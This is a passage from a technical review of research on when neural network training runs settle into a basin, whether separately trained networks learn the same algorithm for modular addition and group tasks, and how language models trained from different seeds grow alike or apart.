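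This is surprising because the same kind of matching reduces barriers between networks with different initialisations, at least somewhat. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions. A better search might find an ordering that works, but they think this is unlikely. Symmetries other than reordering could also be involved. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), for example, aligns independently trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using rotations and other invertible changes in addition to reordering.

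Comparing the copies' representations gives better evidence. Kwok and colleagues compared the output of the last block of layers in each copy, using a version of CKA that expresses dissimilarity as an angle. Earlier and larger perturbations led to less similar representations, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar representations. Because CKA ignores the order of the units, reordering can't account for these differences. Averaging the two copies' outputs also improved test accuracy more when their representations were less similar, which suggests that the differences affected the networks' predictions.

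### Starting from a pretrained network

Most practical training is now fine-tuning, which takes a pretrained network, whose weights already have structure, and continues training it on a new task. If networks become steadily harder to disturb as training goes on, longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable.

Kwok and colleagues found that, on one pair of image tasks, full pretraining made fine-tuned copies of a network harder to separate. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then repeated the experiment with the datasets swapped. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the copies were almost as easy to separate as in ordinary training. After full pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% left barriers of almost zero between the copies.

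Their weights still moved apart, even after a tiny perturbation. In one set of runs, Kwok and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and perturbed one copy at the first fine-tuning step. A perturbation of 0.001% left the finished copies 39.4 apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier between the copies was 0.00 in both cases, so pretraining had already narrowed the possible endpoints to one basin.

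Language models didn't follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of the language model BERT, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on five tasks. As with images, earlier and larger perturbations gave higher barriers. But the most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

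Later checkpoints also led to higher barriers when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They compared checkpoints from after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Language may not be the reason. Kwok and colleagues compared two image transformers with 86 million parameters, one pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and the other also trained afterward on the standard version. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the second had barriers about ten times as high. They had no intermediate checkpoints for these models, so the extra training stands in for longer pretraining, and it may have had other effects.

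Kwok and colleagues suggest that heavily pretrained models may overfit their original data and become brittle when the task changes. They note that before fine-tuning, the 2-million-step MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier ones on the two tasks with the highest barriers. On the question task it scored 44%, against 52% and 54%, but all three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of brittleness. After fine-tuning, that checkpoint scored 91%, higher than either of the others. Longer pretraining improved the model's accuracy on the task and made its final basin easier to change.

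Stability therefore depends on both the network and what it has to learn next. A run that has settled on a basin for one task can become sensitive again when the loss changes. But each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs, and the direction of the effect differs between tasks, so there is no general rule yet for how much pretraining is enough.

The method of fine-tuning may limit how far copies can separate. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between pairs of language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The barriers rose with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even in heavily overfitted models, which the paper takes as a sign that the models never left the pretrained basin. A barrier of that size makes the claim doubtful under the strict definition of a basin. The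 measurements do support a slow drift apart, without a sudden break.

### Language models trained from scratch

Two studies from 2026 split or disturb language models during pretraining. Both measure differences in predictions instead of loss barriers, so they are only partial replications of the work on image classifiers.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they slightly changed the weights of a copy, then trained the original and the copy on the same batches. The model was most sensitive at step 2,000. A perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ at that step changed the model's top prediction for the next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps, but barely changed the loss. It also changed 28 of the model's answers to 200 questions about everyday physics, though accuracy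 stayed at 56.0%. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of the answers.

The contrast persisted after 1,000 further steps, when copies from the sensitive checkpoint disagreed on about 27% of top guesses and copies from the stable one disagreed on 1% to 1.5%. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. These results seem to conflict with the image results, in which nearly all the sensitivity to tiny changes disappeared within the first few per cent of training.

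Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how much the copies' weight updates differed 200 steps later, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed for the purpose. Steps are small late in training, so copies have little chance to separate, and some of the late stability may reflect this rather than a fixed outcome. In the image classifiers, stability set in even with a constant or rising learning rate, so small steps can't fully explain it there. The two sets of results are also compatible if the language-model copies changed many of their close decisions while staying in one basin, but only a barrier measurement could confirm this.

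Copying the weights also doesn't copy everything that affects the rest of training. Liu and colleagues used an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, and disturbing those averages separated the copies about as much as disturbing the weights did. A branching experiment has to copy these averages too, or the two networks won't be in the same state when they split.

The effect was much weaker in a larger model. When Liu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo, perturbed copies disagreed on 2.3% of top guesses after 1,000 steps. Only 64% of the generated texts were still identical, because each new token depends on the ones before it and small disagreements add up over a long passage. This model had already been pretrained, so the result doesn't show how sensitive a model of that size is at the start of training.

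In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) come closer to the original branching experiment. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, copied them at four points during training, and trained the copies on the remaining data in different orders. They then compared the copies with models from entirely separate runs. They measured disagreement by how much pooling several models' predictions lowers the loss below the models' average loss. This difference is zero if the models all agree.

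If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with separate runs, is approximately

lost disagreement ≈ 0.857 × s^0.445

The formula gives a reduction in disagreement of about 8% for copies split after 0.5% of training, 17% after 2.5%, 34% after 12.5% and 70% after 62.5%. It can't hold to the very end of training, where it gives 86%, because copies that share all their training are identical and have lost 100% of their disagreement.

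This curve has no sudden change. Copies that split at 2.5% of training still disagree more than four-fifths as much as separate runs do, although for some image classifiers the basin is already fixed by then. Fort and colleagues similarly found that, within a single basin, copies agreed more the later they split. Predictions seem to become fixed gradually, whether or not the basin does.

### Runs with different starting weights

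Branching experiments follow copies of one network, so they show when a run's final basin is fixed, but not whether runs with different initialisations end up in the same basin. In the one-weight example, the outcome after ten steps is fixed at w = 1 for a run that starts at 0.01 and at w = −1 for a run that starts at −0.01. A branching experiment on either run would find an early onset of stability, even though the two runs end in different basins.

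Frankle and colleagues found that LeNet was stable from the first step, meaning that training noise made no difference to which basin it ended up in. The starting weights alone determined the basin. The experiment didn't test whether other starting weights would have led to the same basin, so it doesn't show that the starting point is unimportant.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that researchers commonly see low-loss straight lines between finished networks only when the networks share the early part of their training or when someone has aligned their weights afterwards. Kwok and colleagues cite work suggesting that curved paths of low loss may connect most or all good solutions, so two networks in different basins needn't be separated by high loss in every direction.

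The early sensitivity may also explain why studies differ on whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, two runs ended in different basins when their starting weights differed in a single number. If so small a change is enough, either source of randomness can separate two runs by itself, and adding the other makes little further difference. This could explain why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models with different starting weights but the same data order disagreed almost as much as models that differed in both. Changing the data order as well added only about 4%, but that may not mean the starting weights matter more.

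## Do networks trained on the same small task find the same algorithm?

For a few small tasks, researchers can compare step by step the algorithms that separately initialised networks use, rather than relying only on barriers and similarity scores. Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

### Adding by rotating

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a whole number p and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

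Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 113 and worked out how one of them solves it. The network turns addition into rotation around a circle. It does this at a handful of frequencies, which are whole numbers k that set how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. With w = 2πk/p, the steps for one frequency are:

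1. Place each input on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Combine the two into the point for a + b, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

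For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the score can be written as 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). The factor of 2 doesn't change which answer scores highest.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1.25 | **2** | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.45 | **2** | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.80 |
| Both added | 0.80 | **4** | 0.80 | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −2.25 |

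Either frequency solves the problem by itself, with a score of 2 for the right answer and 1.25 for the best wrong one. They differ only in which wrong answers score highest, which are 0 and 2 for k = 1 but 4 and 5 for k = 2. Adding the two sets of scores widens the right answer's lead from 0.75 to 3.20, so a network benefits from using several frequencies. The only other choice is k = 3, since k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as k = 3, 2 and 1.

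Relabelling the numbers turns the k = 1 solution into the k = 2 solution. Suppose we double every number, again keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Then 3 becomes 6, 5 becomes 3 and 1 becomes 2, so 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is also true. Every other sum stays true as well, so doubling leaves the addition table unchanged. But a network that uses k = 1 on the doubled numbers gives the score 2cos(2π(2a + 2b − 2c)/7), which is the k = 2 score for the original numbers. Neither frequency therefore suits the task better, so the random starting weights or the random choice of training examples must determine which one the network uses.

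The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula with those five accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Deleting the five frequencies made the network do no better than guessing, while deleting all the others improved its performance slightly.

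The usual similarity scores can be low for networks like these even when they use the same method. The circles for k = 1 and k = 2 arrange the seven numbers in different orders, and the overlap between their coordinates is exactly zero, so the CKA between them is 0. If each network with p = 113 used five frequencies chosen uniformly at random, about 61% of pairs would have none in common. Judged by CKA on the layer that encodes the inputs, these pairs would seem to have learned nothing alike.

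### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking, and it is the obvious candidate for a critical point in networks of this kind.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could follow it as it formed. They measured the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies, which shows how well the rotation circuit works by itself. They also measured the loss after deleting only the key frequencies, which shows how well the network does from memory. Both losses changed smoothly well before the jump, and these changes divide training into three phases.

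- During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs without a general method.
- During circuit formation, the rotation circuit gradually takes shape while test accuracy stays low.
- During cleanup, weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero, removes the memorised part. Test accuracy jumps in this phase, after the circuit is already in place.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, test performance jumps so late because the network must learn a general solution and also lose its memorisation. The memorised part still adds to the scores on pairs that weren't in the training data, and until it shrinks, it can outweigh the right answer.

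*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a widely used explanation of why the general circuit replaces the memorising one. Weight decay favours the circuit that can produce a given score with smaller weights, which is the general circuit once there are enough training examples. Researchers used this explanation to predict that a network that had grokked could lose its test accuracy again if training continued on a much smaller dataset, and experiments confirmed it.

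Runs can grok with different sets of frequencies, so the jump in test accuracy doesn't show when a run settles on its set. The circuit grows gradually before the jump, so a run has already settled on certain frequencies while its test accuracy is still poor.

### From addition to other groups

Addition on a clock face is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, called S5. Chughtai and colleagues found a version of the rotation algorithm that works for any finite group.

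It relies on group representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to every operation a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined operation. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For clock addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, which gives the score in the p = 7 example.

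Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven groups: two of modular (clock) addition, two of the rotations and reflections of a many-sided polygon, and three of permutations. They trained both transformers and plain networks with one hidden layer, using four seeds for each. In every case, the group representations a network learned accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the weights that encode its inputs and outputs.

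The algorithm fit the hidden layer less closely. The product ρ(ab), the one thing the algorithm needs from that layer, accounted for 8% to 17% of the activity, and most of the rest depended on a or b alone. Deletion tests suggest that performance depends on that small share. In the main S5 network, removing the ρ(ab) part for one group representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the parts that depend on a or b alone left the loss unchanged.

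The sign and standard group representations appeared most often in the 50 runs on S5. The sign representation is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Another 4 × 4 representation and two 5 × 5 representations appeared less often. The 6 × 6 representation never appeared, though with only 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. Transformers learned fewer than the plain networks, despite having more parameters.

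Relabelling makes all the frequencies equivalent in clock addition with a prime number, but here it can't turn the single numbers of the sign representation into 6 × 6 matrices. The task itself can therefore favour some solutions over others, and the uneven counts suggest that it does. Chughtai and colleagues expected simpler representations to be more common, and smaller ones were, somewhat. Size doesn't fully explain the counts, though, because networks learned the standard representation more often than the other 4 × 4 version, which would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

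The networks learned representations in a more regular order, nearly always starting with the sign representation, which is easy to learn but can only halve the list of possible answers. In the main S5 run, the network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. In another run, the network learned two representations at different times and test accuracy jumped twice, so grokking is not always a single event, even in one small network.

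### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Two challenges to this picture followed within the year. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks trained on clock addition don't all use the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version whose attention stays constant, so that it can only add the inputs together, and found that it uses a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

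A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on a + b, so the network can still read off the answer. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by that distance. With p = 7 and k = 1, this changes how far the right answer leads the best wrong one (the scores are doubled, as before):

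| Sum | Clock's lead | Pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3 + 5 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 2 + 6 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The Pizza algorithm is weakest when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. A second frequency can make up for this. With k = 2, for example, 2 and 6 are neighbours on the circle, and the lead for 2 + 6 is 0.68.

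Zhong and colleagues tested for this pattern in networks with p = 59. They measured how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains the score almost completely, as in the Pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary transformer 0.85. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary transformer needed only three circles to get every sum right.

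They then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found that networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve instead of a circle. Small changes to the hyperparameters or the initialisation could change the algorithm even when the training data stayed the same. If this is right, even weak universality needs qualifying, because the family of solutions contains several quite different methods.

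The second challenge, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), examined networks trained on rearrangements in the same way as those of Chughtai and colleagues, and concluded that they work with cosets rather than multiplying matrices. One coset of S5 is the set of rearrangements that move object 1 to place 2, which contains 24 of the 120. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 4, and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, the combined rearrangement must belong to that coset. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

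Careful researchers could read the same kind of network in both ways. A table of which object goes to which place is a 5 × 5 matrix of ones and zeros, which splits algebraically into a constant part and the standard representation. A network that tracks these cosets would therefore seem to contain the standard representation in its weights. The two accounts disagree mainly about the hidden layer, where Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm explained the least.

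### One algorithm underneath?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer on a six-hour clock is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first clue narrows the answer to one coset (1, 3 and 5), the second narrows it to another (2 and 5), and only 5 is in both.

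A prime number such as 7 doesn't divide into smaller clocks, so it has no exact clues of this sort, but each frequency gives an approximate one. In the p = 7 example, k = 1 gives high scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 gives high scores to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. The numbers in each set are a fixed step apart, which is 1 for the first set and 4 for the second.

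Their abstract algorithm picks some frequencies at random, builds units that respond to approximate cosets at each frequency, and adds up the results. They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network draws m of them at random for a clock with n numbers, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

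For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For n = 1,000,000, it is 11.3, so twelve frequencies are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number used by the trained networks followed the same kind of curve across many values of n.

The task can influence which frequencies a network learns. Because 66 isn't prime, some of its frequencies give exact cosets and others only approximate ones. No relabelling turns one kind into the other, so we would expect that networks might favour one kind. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with n = 66 favoured the frequencies with exact cosets, as the theory predicted.

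Some of the claimed unity comes from defining an approximate coset so broadly that it can have any length, from three numbers to the whole circle. Any unit whose response rises and falls once around the circle is positive on one unbroken stretch of it, so it automatically satisfies the definition. The claim that could have turned out false is that first-layer units respond this way, and it held across many architectures and settings. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs are an exception to the logarithmic rule, because they use every available frequency. Adding a trainable encoding or another layer cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

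Seven months later, most of the same team went further and argued that the Clock and the Pizza are not even different implementations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the earlier finding that a first-layer unit adds one wave in a to one wave in b. Each wave has a phase, which sets where its peak falls. If the two phases are equal, the unit's input before ReLU is

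cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The right-hand side depends on a and b only through two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, so the patterns for all the units at that frequency lie on a flat disc, which is the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the units depend on four numbers and the patterns lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

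Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among the first-layer units at one frequency, and the patterns formed the same disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks, recorded which pair of inputs made each unit respond most strongly, and measured how far apart the distributions of these pairs were for each kind of network. The two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 apart, while a simpler network that adds its inputs directly was 0.10 to 0.12 from them. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

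This is good evidence about the first layer, but it is harder to reconcile with the final scores, where Zhong and colleagues measured values of 0.17 and 0.85 for networks that supposedly compute in the same way. Both findings can hold if the networks start from the same disc and their output weights remove the dependence on a − b to different degrees. The two algorithms would then be the ends of a continuous range.

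### What still differs between runs

The 2025 replies remove one reported difference between runs, but they don't restore strong universality, because the frequencies can still differ from run to run. McCracken and colleagues' own algorithm uses randomly chosen frequencies. They compare it to a textbook method for searching a set of connected points, which remains the same method even when programmers implement it with different data structures. By that standard the networks learn the same algorithm, but the standard leaves out most of what makes up a circuit. They describe the Clock and the Pizza as "very different" circuits that can compute the same features.

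A defender of strong universality could say that it doesn't matter which frequencies a network uses, since relabelling turns one frequency into another. On this view, we should ignore the difference just as we already ignore the order of the units in a layer.

One reason is that reordering units leaves every output unchanged, whereas changing the frequency alters some of them. Networks with k = 1 and k = 2 can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Both get 3 + 5 right, but noise would push the first towards 0 or 2 and the second towards 4 or 5.

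Relabelling also works for only one frequency at a time. McCracken and colleagues rescale each group of units separately, so that every group seems to have frequency 1, but a real network has several groups, and a single relabelling has to apply to them all. With p = 113, there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and only 56 relabellings that change the frequencies in different ways, so at least 68,211 of the choices differ even after relabelling. Some of these choices separate right from wrong answers better than others.

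The torus raises a similar problem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found it in networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together. They point out that a linear map turns the torus into the disc, and suggest that universality may mean learning either one shared shape or a linear projection of it. But no linear map turns the disc back into the torus, so a score based on linear prediction would be perfect when predicting the disc from the torus and poor in the other direction.

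The evidence from clock addition still supports weak universality, though the family of algorithms now looks smaller and better organised than it did in 2023. The evidence for other groups is weaker. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use exact or approximate cosets on every group, but they tested only clock addition and relied on the earlier coset study for rearrangements. Someone who understands one of these networks can predict the general method of the next, but would have to examine the new network to find out which frequencies it uses and where its answers are least secure.

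### Which frequencies survive

If the task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses, the starting weights might. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on clock addition with p = 59, which has 29 possible frequencies. Each number starts as a random list of values, which contains a little of every frequency. During training, most of these components shrink to almost nothing, and three to five remain as clear circles.

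Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency in the starting values. They then trained the network 50 times from those same values, with new random weights elsewhere and a new random choice of training pairs each time. Across ten sets of starting values, a frequency's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. So the starting values strongly influence which frequencies survive, but the other random choices also affect the result.

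Ding and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing the frequencies' initial strengths directly. When they raised one frequency well above the rest before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they lowered it well below the average, it rarely did. In another test, they made two frequencies strong and all the others almost zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often when the two were closer in strength. Some networks still revived a near-zero frequency, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

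Frequencies that shrank more slowly over the first few training steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using initial strength and early change in strength separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is impressive only if the test contained similar numbers of each, because if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time. The interventions are much stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

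Networks keep several frequencies because one isn't enough in practice. With p = 7, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of 0.75, but with p = 59 the lead is only about 0.01. Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from their networks. With one circle the networks couldn't do the task, with two the loss was high, and with three it was close to zero. So whether a network keeps a frequency depends on the others. A simple set of linear equations, in which each frequency's growth depends on the others' current strengths, reproduced the training curves well. Some pairs of frequencies increased each other's growth, while others reduced it.

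Chance differences at the start largely decide which frequencies survive training, but the training setup affects how many do. More frequencies survived when each number was represented by a longer list of values, and fewer survived with stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise.

### When the outcome settles

A strong starting frequency usually wins, but this doesn't tell us how late in training the outcome can still change. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) applied to grokking the kind of branching experiment that researchers had used on image classifiers. They copied runs at many points on the plateau between fitting the training data and generalising. In each copy they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to normal and continued training.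 The copies included the optimiser's running averages, so only the weight decay differed. They trained 239,260 copies from 70 original runs on three tasks, one of which was clock addition with p = 67.

They compared each copy with its original at the point where each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the barrier in test loss between them. In general, early changes could lead a copy to a solution separated from the original's by a high barrier. Later changes led to lower barriers, which were already nearly zero for some changes made while test accuracy was still no better than guessing. In clock addition, barriers were low even for changes made well before the stage at which changes began to affect timing in an orderly way.

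Late disturbances could no longer easily change the solution the copy reached, but they still affected when it generalised. A burst of stronger weight decay made it generalise sooner, and a burst of weaker weight decay delayed it, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Lin and Wang compare training at this stage to a ball rolling down a valley that grows deeper and narrower, where a push can speed the ball up or slow it down but not send it into the next valley.

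The result for clock addition is more convincing than those for the other two tasks because Lin and Wang used 16 consecutive seeds without selecting among them. For the task of deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, only 105 of 1,000 runs had a long enough plateau and a clean enough jump, and Lin and Wang studied 30 of those. For the third task, 24 of 508 runs qualified. Runs that generalise gradually or in several stages might settle on different algorithms.

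The low barriers suggest that late copies keep the same frequencies as their originals, though barriers don't measure frequencies directly. The copies share their starting weights, as in the earlier branching experiments. Runs that start from different weights can still end up with different frequencies, and on clock addition with a prime number, nothing in the task would push them toward the same ones.

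## Do language models trained from different seeds grow more alike?

Nobody fully understands how a language model predicts text, so researchers can't compare whole algorithms between seeds as they can for clock addition. Instead, they compare the models' predictions, which are easy to measure, and a few internal parts that they partly understand. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of small language models, and the extra versions that van der Wal and colleagues trained from different seeds.

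### Measuring agreement between predictions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Fehlauer and colleagues measure how far apart two runs are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two runs give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s) in the same context, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

where the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two runs give identical probabilities, and it grows as they differ. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one run gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. Fehlauer and colleagues average over pairs of runs and over contexts, then put a minus sign in front, so that a higher value means the runs are more alike.

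They chose this measure over correlation, which can understate or overstate how similar two models' predictions are. Two untrained models spread their probability almost evenly over all tokens, so their predictions are nearly the same, but the small deviations from an even spread are random, so the correlation is close to zero. Two models that have learned only how common each word is can have a correlation close to 1 even if one is far more confident than the other.

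Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used 4,662 tokens of text that the models hadn't trained on, and checkpoints that each came after roughly twice as many training steps as the last.

### Four phases

The runs did not simply grow more alike as they trained. Similarity went through four phases.

- Until about step 16, it hardly changes. The starting weights make every model give all tokens nearly equal probability, and the learning rate is still very small.
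- Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly grow more alike. They learn how common each token is and predict accordingly, whatever the context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they quickly grow less alike, as they start to use the context.
- After about step 2,000, they slowly grow more alike again. Larger models do this faster. The smallest barely do it at all, and end training about as far apart as they began.

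Because the checkpoints are so widely spaced, the boundaries are approximate.

The runs grow more alike in the second phase because a model that ignores context can do no better than match the word frequencies, and the data have only one set of frequencies. The third phase is more surprising because the runs grow less alike even though the loss keeps falling, which means each run is getting closer to the true probabilities.

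To see how this can happen, suppose the next word is always "butter" or "lightning", both equally common overall. "Butter" follows "bread and" 90% of the time, and "lightning" follows "thunder and" 90% of the time.

| What the two runs have learned | Loss of each run | Divergence between them |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.69 | 0 |
| One knows what follows "bread and", the other what follows "thunder and" | 0.51 | 0.44 |
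| Both know both | 0.33 | 0 |

The loss falls at every stage, while the divergence rises and then disappears. If real runs learn uses of context in different orders, they would diverge in the same way until each had learned what the others had.

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that perfect predictors would all give the same probabilities. Two runs can therefore disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Larger models fit text better, which leaves them less room to disagree and may partly explain why they grow alike faster. Runs that agree because they are accurate may still work differently inside.

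### Why the runs turn back towards each other

The start of the fourth phase coincides with the formation of induction heads. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in a transformer layer. For each token, it weights that token and the earlier ones to set how much information it takes from each. An induction head uses these weights to continue repeated sequences. For example, when a text mentions Marie Curie, a head in an earlier layer marks "Curie" as the token that came after "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the induction head finds that mark and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

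Fehlauer and colleagues tracked this ability indirectly, by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage when it sees the previous 400 tokens instead of the previous 50. This benefit from long context began to rise at about the step where the runs stopped diverging. They suggest that induction heads may make training more stable as well as helping models use context. The only evidence for this so far is the timing. Testing it would require preventing the heads from forming and checking whether the runs still converged after diverging.

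Fehlauer and colleagues also suggest that the phases could partly be a product of learning-rate warm-up, because Pythia's learning rate rises during the early steps, when similarity changes fastest. In a regression on their results, the three smallest model sizes had different effects on similarity even though all three used the same learning rate, so warm-up isn't the only influence on how alike the runs are. But warm-up could still determine the timing of the phases. Training the same models with warm-ups of different lengths would be a better test.

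The pattern in Pythia's next-word predictions also appeared when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from each of a set of pairs. MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also diverged and then slowly grew more alike again. They have no checkpoints from their first 20,000 steps apart from the start, so it's unclear whether they went through the first two phases.

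Van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers and found that agreement fell early and never recovered, which matches only the first part of the pattern. The probabilities may move closer together without changing many of the choices.

### Common words and rare words

The average combines very different results for common and rare words. When the next token was common, the runs lost little of their similarity in the third phase, but when it was rare, they diverged sharply and ended training further apart than they had started. Two untrained models give nearly the same probabilities because neither has learned anything yet. By the end of training, they have learned different things about the contexts where rare words occur.

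The models' predictions also ended up more similar for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nouns did worst. Whether they were singular, plural or names, their final similarity was no higher than at the start. A regression that included both word frequency and part of speech supported an effect of each, which suggests the difference isn't only due to function words usually being common.

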